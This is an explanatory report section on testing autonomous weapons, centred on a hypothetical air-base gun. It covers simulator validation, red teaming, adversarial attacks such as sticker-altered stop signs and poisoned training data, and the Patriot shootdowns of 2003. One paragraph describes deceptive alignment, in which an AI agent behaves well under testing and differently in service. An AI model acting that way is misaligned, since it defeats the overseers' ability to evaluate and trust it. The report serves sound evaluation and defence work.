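Simulation lets testers run cases that are too numerous, expensive or dangerous to try with real aircraft. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can put autonomous software through trillions of scenarios. For the air-base gun, engineers could generate images of helicopters in heavy rain from every angle and feed them to the classifier. They could then run the software on the gun's own computer to check that it decides in time. They could also send simulated targets to the real gun while an operator sits at the console.

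DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, concedes that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". It also insists that testers compare a simulator's predictions with results from physical tests. For the gun, this could work as follows:

1. Testers choose a few dozen conditions, including some near the edge of the operating envelope.
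2. They run the simulator first and record its predictions, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the answers.
3. They fly the same conditions with real helicopters.
4. They compare the averages and also the spread, because a simulator can get the average right while making the results look too consistent.
5. If the two disagree, they correct the simulator and repeat the earlier simulated tests.

Counting failures is a weak way to compare a simulator with live tests. Suppose the simulator predicts that the software mislabels one helicopter in 50, while the true rate is one in 25. Fifty live passes would produce no failures about 13 per cent of the time, so the simulator could look more accurate than it is. Testers learn more by comparing measurements that every pass provides, such as the range at which the radar first detects the helicopter and the classifier's score at each moment.

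A simulator's agreement with live tests is only limited evidence that it is accurate in conditions the testers didn't fly. A simulator that matches live results in light rain may still simulate heavy rain badly. Engineers call such differences between simulation and reality the reality gap, and Farrell and colleagues describe a debris-catching robotic arm that encountered it.

#### The F-35 simulator

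Building and validating a simulator can take years, as it did for the American F-35 fighter. Test ranges could not reproduce the dense modern air defences that the aircraft might face, so its operational tests included 64 missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility in Maryland where pilots fly simulated F-35s from replica cockpits. Live trials began in December 2018, but simulator delays kept crews from finishing the 64 missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than planned. By then Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 F-35s, so the simulator's results came too late to influence most of those purchases.

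An F-35 pilot can respond to something the simulator left out. Validating the simulator matters even more for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because an error in the simulated targets could directly affect its decisions.

#### Tuning and testing on the same simulator

A classifier can learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator draws every helicopter's rotor as a sharp disc, whereas a real camera records a faint blur. A classifier trained on the simulator's images may learn to recognise helicopters by the disc. It would then score well on new images from the same simulator but do badly at the base.

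Repeated tuning creates a second problem, even with accurate images. Suppose engineers make 20 versions of the classifier, each of which really mislabels one helicopter in 50, and test each on 300 simulated helicopters. They should expect six mistakes per version. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one version makes two mistakes or fewer. If the engineers choose that version and report its score, it will look about three times as good as it is.

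To prevent this, the Department of Defense manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers keep from the developers. The dataset must include both unfamiliar cases and ones like those in training, but it may be partly or wholly synthetic. If the same simulator produced the training and test images, keeping the test images secret would stop engineers from tuning to particular pictures but would not expose the sharp rotor discs. Independent, government-owned simulators, which the guidebook recommends, help with that, as do photographs of real helicopters.

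### Assumptions behind the number

The figure of 299 assumes that the trials are independent, that the software stays the same, and that the weapon meets the same mix of conditions in testing as in service. An autonomous weapon can violate all three assumptions.

Flying many test passes in each sortie is efficient, but it can easily make the results less independent. Suppose a team collects 299 clean passes in 13 sorties of 23 passes each. The passes within a sortie share a helicopter, a pilot and the same weather, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If all the passes in a sortie always had the same result, the team would have only 13 independent trials, which would rule out only a failure rate above about 21 per cent. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between passes in the same sortie, the 299 passes would count as about 55 independent ones and would rule out a rate above about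 5 per cent. The same problem arises when engineers count thousands of video frames from one flight as thousands of tests.

The software on a gun with a fixed classifier stays the same, apart from the map of birds it builds up beside the marsh. But if engineers correct a fault after the hundredth pass, they can't simply add the earlier passes to the later ones, because a different version produced them. Software that learns in service changes continuously, so its test results don't all come from the same version. The Department of Defense guidebook describes test results for such systems as a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could affect how it crosses other brown ground. Learning from common situations can also erase what a system had learned about rare but important ones.

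Combat violates the assumption about conditions more than any other. An enemy chooses drones and tactics to defeat the gun, and the mix of aircraft over the base changes over the course of the war. A weapon's own side may also find new uses for it. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Successful trials against buildings, however many, would have provided little evidence about that use. An autonomous weapon may also have no crew to work out how to adapt.

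Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Suppose the classifier labels a helicopter as a drone for three seconds, but the monitor blocks the shot because another aircraft is nearby. Testers who count only attempted shots will record a success, although the gun might have fired if the other aircraft hadn't been there. Counting only classifier errors can mislead too. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A classifier could be right about 99 camera frames in 100 and still be wrong during the half-second that determines whether the gun fires.

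### Whether testing can capture the behaviour of autonomous weapons

In their 2025 white paper, Colijn and Podar argue that testing cannot capture all the risks of autonomous weapons. They call the problem "immeasurability" because testers cannot measure a behaviour they did not think to measure, and self-adapting systems may develop behaviours their designers did not anticipate. They conclude that nobody can ensure such weapons will work as intended in all scenarios.

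Putting an upper limit on a weapon's failure rate in a defined setting is much easier than proving that it behaves well everywhere. No finite number of clean trials can show that the failure rate is zero, and some of a trillion possible combinations of conditions will always go untested. The same is true of a conventional missile, but militaries still learn enough about missiles to decide when to use them.

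Testers can also measure the effect of conditions they never thought of. If they leave the unloaded gun beside the runway for a year and record how it labels everything that flies past, they will sample fog, dirty lenses and unusual paint schemes roughly as often as these occur. Statistical confidence comes from how testers draw the sample, so they don't need to understand every cause of failure.

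This method can miss rare conditions. If one helicopter pass in 1,000 involves some dangerous combination, there is a 74 per cent chance that 299 randomly chosen passes will not include it. The gun could fail every time that combination occurred and still record no failures in the test. The low average failure rate would be accurate, but it would not protect a crew that met that combination. Testers therefore need random sampling to estimate the average failure rate and deliberate searches to find the dangerous exceptions.

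Colijn and Podar raise a more serious problem, which AI researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under supervision and differently in service. More trials would not help, because being tested would change the behaviour that testers wanted to measure. This seems unlikely in the gun's classifier, which only scores images, and more relevant to an AI agent that plans, remembers and could work out that it was being tested.

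Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrow claims about such agents. They point out that established methods never required a list of every behaviour in advance. Testers only need to be able to divide up or bound the possible behaviours well enough "for a sample to stand for the whole". Agents meet that condition less well, so a claim about one would have to cover a bounded mission and include a measurement of how much its behaviour varies between runs.

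Both papers reject broad assurances for systems that change as they operate, but they differ over whether people can keep a weapon inside limits narrow enough to test. People can restrict the gun to particular sectors, hours and levels of rainfall much more easily than they can control the appearance of whatever flies past. A test result could therefore support a claim such as "in light rain, the software mislabels fewer than one in 50 of the base's own silent helicopters", but not a claim about all crewed aircraft.

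The US Department of Defense guidebook similarly says that no single test method can supply enough evidence, and that testers should combine simulation, mathematical analysis and live trials into one argument. It also accepts weaker evidence about the main software when a validated run-time monitor can stop unsafe actions. That is reasonable for the gun's sector limit but not for the silent helicopter, because the monitor does not protect a helicopter that the software has mislabelled.

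The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the gun's classifier does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that assigned drones to the base's four guns. The department's companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems during development, but its advice is not binding.

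These documents may soon change. In March 2026, GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. GAO had recommended that testers plan around digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. If the Pentagon follows that advice, more of the evidence for a weapon like the gun will come from simulation, and reviewers will rely more on live flights to check the simulation.

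## Testing against an opponent who adapts

The failure rates from the air-base gun's trials are averages over the conditions that testers chose or happened to meet. An enemy looks for the conditions in which the gun performs worst and recreates them, so a gun with a low average failure rate can still fail badly in war.

Suppose drones can approach the base in 100 ways, which differ in height, speed, direction and light, and testers try each one equally often. The gun stops every drone in 99 of them and none in the other, so its failure rate in testing is 1 per cent. If the enemy sends 20 drones each night and picks their approaches at random, about one gets through every five nights. If the enemy learns which approach works and can repeat it every time, all 20 get through each night. If only nine in ten drones repeat it successfully, about 18 get through.

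Let *wᵢ* be the share of attacks that take place in condition *i*, and *fᵢ* the gun's failure rate in that condition. The average failure rate is:

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ*.

Testers set the share of each condition to match what they expect in service, but in combat the enemy sets it. If the enemy can make every attack take place in the condition where the weapon fails most often, the overall failure rate rises to the largest *fᵢ*.

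A second gun might have the same average but miss 1 drone in 100 at random, whatever the approach, so the enemy would gain nothing by searching for a weakness. Over a few hundred trials, the two guns would probably record similar numbers of failures. Testers could tell them apart only by checking whether the failures cluster in particular conditions and then repeating the trials in those conditions.

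The enemy may find the first gun's weakness quickly. If it sends each drone by a different approach, it will succeed within five nights and has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within three. It only needs to see which drone hit something, and does not need access to the software. Some weaknesses are harder to exploit because they depend on conditions the enemy cannot control, such as fog. Testers should therefore record how badly the gun performs in each weak condition and how easily an enemy could bring that condition about.

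An enemy can also undermine the safety case for helicopters. That case assumes that a helicopter with two transponders fails to answer on only one pass in 100,000. Suppose an enemy jams the interrogator during 100 passes, and the software records each missing reply as a helicopter's failure to answer. With the safety case's other figures unchanged, the expected number of shootdowns in those 100 passes is 100 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.02, which is 500 times the estimate for the gun's 20-year life. If the software recognises the jamming, the gun holds fire.

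Good test results in normal conditions may not carry over once an adversary is present. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) goes slightly too far in arguing that a model validated only in normal conditions "provides no evidence" of how it behaves against an adversary, since a gun that misses drones on a calm day is unlikely to do better under attack.

### Kinds of interference

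An enemy can interfere with the gun before it enters service as well as during an attack:

| Kind | What the enemy does | What testers of the gun need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and decoys | Presents false targets, or makes a drone resemble something harmless | Whether cheap decoys use up the gun's time and ammunition |
| Camouflage | Makes a drone harder to pick out from its background | How much warning time the gun loses |
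| Jamming | Drowns out radar or radio signals | Whether the gun and its operator notice, and what happens next |
| False navigation signals | Gives a mobile weapon the wrong position | Whether the lorry-mounted gun detects the error before its sector shifts |
| Altered inputs to the classifier | Changes an object's appearance so that software mislabels it, though a person would not | Whether the effect lasts as the object moves |
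| Corrupted training data | Plants false or mislabelled examples where developers will collect them | Where each image came from, and whether a retrained version still does well on trusted images |
| Cyber attack | Breaks into computers or data links | Whether an intruder could change the sector, the map or the monitor's limits |

An enemy could corrupt the gun's data, because developers who need pictures of shop-bought drones will probably take many of them from public sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the same pressure to use outside data in software that advises commanders. Such software generally works better with more data, which encourages forces to mix commercial and public data with their own. Normal firing trials might never reveal the corruption, since an enemy could limit it to a single type of drone.

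Testers who concentrate on the classifier will miss much of this. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer who manages research on the subject at DARPA, as saying that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model". His examples include the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. An enemy can also combine methods. Jamming that slightly degrades the radar may do little harm alone, but it forces the gun to rely on its camera, which camouflage can then defeat.

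The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, and that the difference lies in the consequences once forces depend on the software. The first claim seems right for break-ins and jamming, which testers already know how to represent. It is less convincing for altered inputs, because the attacker needs no access to the computer and the software runs exactly as written.

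### From altered images to physical objects

By 2014 researchers could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing its input, sometimes too slightly for a person to see. Such an attack is harder against a real camera, because distance blurs fine detail and changes in angle or light alter the picture.

Experiments from 2017 gave conflicting results about whether the attacks work on physical objects. Jiajun Lu and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and the software still classified most of the pictures correctly. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues then designed stickers to work across a range of viewpoints. A classifier misclassified their altered stop sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving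 car.

The second result shows that an attacker who plans for changing viewpoints can overcome some of the difficulty they cause. It is weak evidence about the air-base gun, which tracks small objects turning in flight up to several kilometres away and compares the camera image with radar. The experiments are also old, as are the classifiers they used. To find out whether such attacks work on the gun, testers would have to fly altered drones past it in each permitted level of rain.

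Better evidence from the field is scarce. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers typically test such attacks under "relatively pristine control" and have not demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most laboratory attackers control the data completely and have access to the AI's inner workings. A real enemy may have neither advantage. But the lack of operational demonstrations leaves the risk unknown, and a programme office should not treat it as evidence that the gun is safe.

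In early 2019, DARPA announced its first large programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's view that effective defences "may prove significantly more difficult than designing new attacks". Engineers had built most existing defences against particular known attacks, and GARD set out to find defences that would work against whole categories of attack.

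What GARD has published is mainly equipment for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists four products:

- Armory, a virtual testbed on which researchers try defences against attacks in repeatable scenarios
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for evaluating and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in real scenes
- a set of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence, for researchers to practise on.

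The list contains no figure for how much harder any defence made an attacker's work. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that the agency had passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The air-base gun's testers could use the toolbox to attack the classifier on stored images. This would cost little and would reveal gross weaknesses. DARPA (2021) describes Armory as a way to try defences against *known* attacks, so a good result would not show how the gun copes with a new one.

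### The Marines and the robot

The best-known story of people outwitting a military detector involved no specialist technique. Paul Scharre writes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, then invited Marines to defeat it on the seventh. According to Business Insider, eight Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

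All eight Marines evaded the AI security camera. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another hid behind parts of a fir tree. The engineers had trained the system on people walking, not on people hidden by a box or a tree. Scharre told Task & Purpose that "an algorithm is brittle" and that there will always be such edge cases (*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*).

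This is a weak measurement because it rests on a DARPA official's recollection in a book, with no published count of how often the robot detected people who walked up normally that day. Eight undetected approaches would rule out only a detection rate above about 31 per cent, even if the attempts were independent, and they may not have been, since some of the Marines worked in pairs. A newer detector, trained on more varied examples, might well have detected the box.

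The trial is more useful as a lesson in how to test. The Marines didn't need the robot's code to fool it, because they had a clear goal, were free to try odd things, and could guess what the robot had learned. A random sample of people walking towards it, however large, would never have included a somersault. Similarly, a few drone pilots free to improvise for an afternoon might expose a weakness in the gun that hundreds of scripted flights had missed.

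### SABER's red teams

A red team is a group authorised to play the enemy and show defenders which attacks work. American forces have long used red teams to attack computer networks, but Bastian (2025) told potential contractors in March of that year, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that no equivalent existed for battlefield AI. No Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying such teams, and there was no suitable testing ground. SABER is DARPA's attempt to build a model red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare.

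Bastian's plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle tries to cross terrain while the red team interferes with its perception. In the second, a drone tries to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team can learn from one and try again, which most ordinary trials don't allow.

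The programme scores the red team with this formula:

*R* = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*𝒸*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added, and the three weights *θ* sum to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the target scores for the next three are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it.

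Suppose the vehicle averages 10 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 4 under attack, so *P* is 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a time score of 0.5 and a cost score of 0.3, *R* is 2.5. Another attack that only slowed the vehicle to 8 kilometres an hour, but took almost no time or money, would also give an *R* of about 2.5. Any report on a weapon needs to list the three components separately, because a commander would want to know which of the two attacks the enemy has. For the drone, Bastian's table gives the measure under attack as the mission failure rate. That would lower *R* as more missions failed, so he presumably means the success rate.

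SABER covers attacks that mislead the AI. It leaves out traditional jamming or hacking that has other effects, such as cutting the link between a gun and its console. The air-base gun would need tests against both kinds of attack.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. Contractors were still joining SABER in 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. SABER has so far produced a method and a scoring system, but no public evidence of how easily a red team can defeat a current military system.

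### Running a test with an opponent

The gun's red team should include people who know how the likely enemy fights, people who build and fly drones, and specialists in radio interference, computer security and machine learning. SABER's plan similarly mixes military operators with companies and government laboratories. The developer has to supply access and technical help but should not choose the team or approve its ideas, because the developer benefits if the team finds no faults.

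Testers then decide what the attacking team may know. At the lowest level, it sees only what an enemy outside the fence could see. At the next, it has a captured gun to experiment on, and at the highest, it also has the source code and training images. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) says that the teams that own the vehicles and drones start sharing details when the SABER programme begins.

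Starting with a team that has full knowledge of the weapon usually saves time. If that team finds nothing serious, a less informed one probably wouldn't either. If it does find a weakness, testers can give a second team less information and see whether it finds the same one. It would be unwise to assume that the enemy knows nothing, since guns and drones get captured in war and the enemy learns something from every engagement.

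The team also needs time to adapt, because one day of attacks tests only its first ideas. Testers might give it three rounds a fortnight apart and let it study the results of each. The gun's software should stay fixed within a round. If engineers repair a weakness between rounds, the team should repeat its earlier attacks and look for new ones. Search-based testing can also help. A program repeatedly changes the conditions of a simulated attack and keeps the changes that make the weapon do worse. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* describes the method as directly usable in defence, but lists jamming, false signals and loss of sensors as next steps.

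Testers need to set the stopping rule beforehand, as in ordinary trials. SABER's plan sets dates and targets for the red team but does not define when a system has survived enough attacks. For the gun, the office could stop when the team has spent an agreed budget, or when two successive rounds have produced no new kind of failure. It should stop early if the team finds an easy, repeatable way to make the gun fire at helicopters, because officials would learn little from further attacks until engineers fixed that flaw.

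The result is not a failure rate for the gun, because nobody knows how often an enemy will use each attack. A useful report on the gun might read:

A team of four with a captured gun, but no source code, spent 12 days and about £15,000 finding an approach that got 17 of 20 drones past the gun. The operator noticed nothing unusual. After a software change, the same team needed 40 days to find another approach, which got 6 of 20 drones through.

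Testers can use ordinary statistics on the repeated flights. The attack succeeded in 17 of 20, so its true success rate is probably between 62 and 97 per cent. That range applies only to this attack on this version of the gun. If the team had found no working attack in 12 days, it would have needed to report that result rather than a failure rate of zero.

The operator's reaction belongs in the report because a deceived gun may look like a broken one. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which analysed five scenarios for the British government, found that ordinary malfunctions are hard to distinguish from deliberate attacks, which can lead to miscalculation. If the gun fires at a neighbouring country's aircraft, a government might blame an enemy for a software fault or treat an attack as a fault to be repaired. Testers can check whether investigators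 can tell the difference by giving them the gun's records afterwards, without telling them which failures the red team caused.

### What a red team can miss

Red teams tend to share their own side's assumptions. British or American officers may picture an enemy who uses expensive equipment as they were trained to, and overlook someone with a cardboard box. One answer is to bring in outsiders. In MeriTalk, GARD's manager compared the problem with cryptography, which has improved because specialists publish their methods and let anyone try to break them. A programme office can't publish a gun's weaknesses, but it could invite an ally's forces, another service or a group of hobby pilots to test it under secrecy agreements. Automated search doesn't share the officers' habits, but it can try only what engineers thought to put in the simulator.

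Secrecy can also prevent intelligence officers from telling the company that makes the gun about a new enemy jammer. SABER has formal boundaries between its classified, restricted and open work for this reason. A cleared government team can run the secret attack itself and describe only its effect to the company, for example that the radar loses small tracks above a certain level of noise. Engineers can often work with that, but they will struggle if the details of the signal matter, and the fix may then have to wait until some of them have clearances.

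Hardening the gun against one attack can leave it open to others. A classifier that engineers have retrained to recognise disguised drones may also mistake more helicopters for drones, so the office would have to repeat the helicopter trials. Engineers also tend to tune a defence to the attacks they have seen, so the red team should keep some attacks secret and use them only on the finished version.

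One reply is that a defence can be worth having even if it isn't perfect. If an attack takes 40 days instead of 12, defenders have more time to notice and respond, and some enemies will give up. The gain is smaller against a state that can spend years on the problem and share the solution with all its units. Against such an enemy, protections that don't depend on recognising the trick are more useful. A second gun with different sensors forces the enemy to find two weaknesses that work at once. The rule that blocks automatic fire while the tower has a helicopter out still holds even if a drone or signal fools the classifier, provided nobody has tampered with the tower's records.

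## Why performance in combat differs from performance in tests

A weapon can perform worse in war than in trials even if the enemy never tries to deceive it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The published findings do not list Iraqi deception as a cause of either loss. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify objects.

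### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot uses a radar, a control station and launchers to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

The Patriot system did well against the targets it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight successes and one probable success. In one respect, the system did better in combat than in its trials. According to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*, the newest Patriot missile finished operational testing without demonstrating ripple fire, in which a crew launches missiles at a target in quick succession. In Iraq,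 crews used ripple fire successfully against two ballistic missiles.

An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards them on their radar. They interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

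The software classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their practice had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. It says they had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal says less than a minute, and adds that the operators were newly trained and that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a US Army psychologist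 who studied the shootdowns for the army, gives less than ten seconds and does not explain the difference. The difference matters to anyone designing a test, because a crew might have time to call a neighbouring unit in a minute but would not in ten seconds.

Two means of identification failed that night. Coalition aircraft carried transponders that could answer an encrypted signal (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had checked its transponder before engine start and found no fault. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had procedures for flying home with a failed transponder but no reason to use them.

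The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. Investigators believed this may have made it harder to obtain the codes, and it left the crew knowing less about nearby air traffic. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado anyway, because a power failure in the transponder could have disabled both modes.

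Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a battery fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard contributed to the second shootdown, on 2 April. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18.

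In Hawley's account, the new safeguard gave one order two meanings, and nobody discovered this until a crew obeyed it. The official account differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The published summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that the command centre had to launch quickly, which suggests that the officer did mean to fire. The summary does not explain the misidentification. Hawley's explanation may be better informed because he had read the inquiry documents, but many of them remain classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

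### What the earlier tests had covered

Both main weaknesses had appeared before the war. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had revealed errors in how Patriot classified tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully correct them, and the findings did not reach the people who trained the crews.

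Nobody had tested whether crews could catch the software's errors, but the army assumed they could. It classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance, and testers often assessed it through questionnaires and interviews. They therefore had evidence that the software made mistakes, but none that the software and crew together were safe.

Random test flights would probably not have revealed how serious Patriot's risk to friendly aircraft was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have needed more than 61,000 flights without a shootdown. Yet two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The same events give a much lower rate per sortie than per engagement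 because coalition aircraft flew so many sorties and the enemy fired so few missiles.

A deliberate test would have cost far less. Testers could have flown one friendly aircraft with its transponder off along the planned return route, towards a battery with no link to its headquarters, and watched what the crew did. They would not have learned how often such a flight would occur in war, but they might have discovered that the battery would fire at the aircraft.

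After the second shootdown, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That greatly reduced the risk to aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. The army also changed the software, the command arrangements and some of the training. In a test of the upgraded software a few years later, Hawley's team still saw friendly aircraft shot down in the exercise far too often. He wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

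### The same classifier with a different target mix

The mix of friendly and enemy traffic differs between a test range and a base. Because of this mix, the same score threshold can be safe at a base under attack and dangerous at a quiet one. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

Suppose the air-base gun's classifier flags 95 per cent of hostile drones as hostile and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On a test range, half the tracks are hostile, because testers pay for each flight and want plenty of targets. Out of 10,000 tracks, the classifier flags 4,750 hostile drones and 50 other objects, so 99 per cent of its flags are right.

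At the base, most tracks are friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and birds. If 2 per cent are hostile drones, 10,000 tracks include 200 of them and 9,800 other objects. The classifier correctly flags 190 of the drones and wrongly flags 98 of the other objects, so only 66 per cent of its flags are correct, although the software is the same as in the tests.

In general, if *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags, and *q* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is:

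*R* = *hd* ÷ [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*q*].

| Hostile share of tracks | Correct flags per 10,000 tracks | Wrong flags per 10,000 tracks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (test range) | 4,750 | 50 | 99 per cent |
| 2 per cent (air base) | 190 | 98 | 66 per cent |
| 1 in 4,001 (the ratio in Iraq) | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3 per cent |

The last row shows how low an error rate has to be when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. It does not describe Patriot. At an error rate of 1 per cent, Patriot would have wrongly flagged about 410 of 41,000 flights, and its real rate must have been much lower.

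For 99 per cent of its flags at the base to be correct, the gun's classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,100 friendly or neutral tracks, a fiftyfold improvement. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 15,300 such tracks without a wrong flag. Recorded traffic could supply that many fairly easily, though tracks from the same flight would not be independent.

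The mix also changes from hour to hour. During a raid by twenty drones, with only five other objects in view, 99.7 per cent of flags would be right. An hour later, with the raid over and transport aircraft landing again, most flags could be wrong. Testers should therefore report *d* and *q* separately, not just the share of flags that were right on the range. Officers at each base can then calculate how likely a flag is to be right in their own traffic. A crew trained only on the range will have learned that flags are almost always right, and may still believe this at a base where a third of them are wrong.

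### Guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

The calculation so far keeps the classifier's two error rates fixed, but they also change in combat. Interference is one of the main reasons, and some of the clearest figures on its effects come from the war in Ukraine.

DOT&E had already reported in 2003 that field tests had found potential weaknesses in weapons that relied on GPS, and that testers had passed the results to forces in Iraq. But Iraq never jammed GPS on the scale that Russia later did.

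Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that the shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia adapted its jamming. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in the American press in May 2024, described a slower fall to below 10 per cent over some months of 2023. Ukraine then stopped using the shell.

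A gun crew needs between one and two shells per hit on average at a 70 per cent hit rate, and about 17 at 6 per cent. Neither account gives the number of shells behind its percentages, and the assessments came from Ukraine, which was asking its suppliers for better weapons. Still, the two accounts roughly agree on how low the hit rate fell, and the decline is more credible because Ukraine abandoned an expensive weapon mid-war.

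Jamming was sometimes only one of several causes. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in April 2024 that a ground-launched version of an existing air-launched weapon had not worked in Ukraine. He did not name the weapon, but reporters took him to mean the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb. LaPlante blamed electromagnetic interference, dirt on the ground, and the tactics for using it. The original bomb had a good record from aircraft, but that record offered little assurance that a version fired from the ground would work in combat.

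Jamming also breaks the radio link between a small drone and its pilot. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. Software that recognises or follows the chosen target through the drone's camera can let the drone finish its attack after the link fails. Bondar, who proposed the broader definition of an autonomous weapon, wrote in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

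These figures suggest that onboard recognition can restore much of the success rate lost to jamming. However, they are wartime estimates without a controlled comparison. Units may have given the drones with onboard recognition to better pilots or used them against easier targets. A success rate also leaves out what the unsuccessful drones hit. A reviewer of an autonomous weapon would want to know how many missed harmlessly and how many followed the wrong vehicle, and there seem to be no reliable public figures for either.

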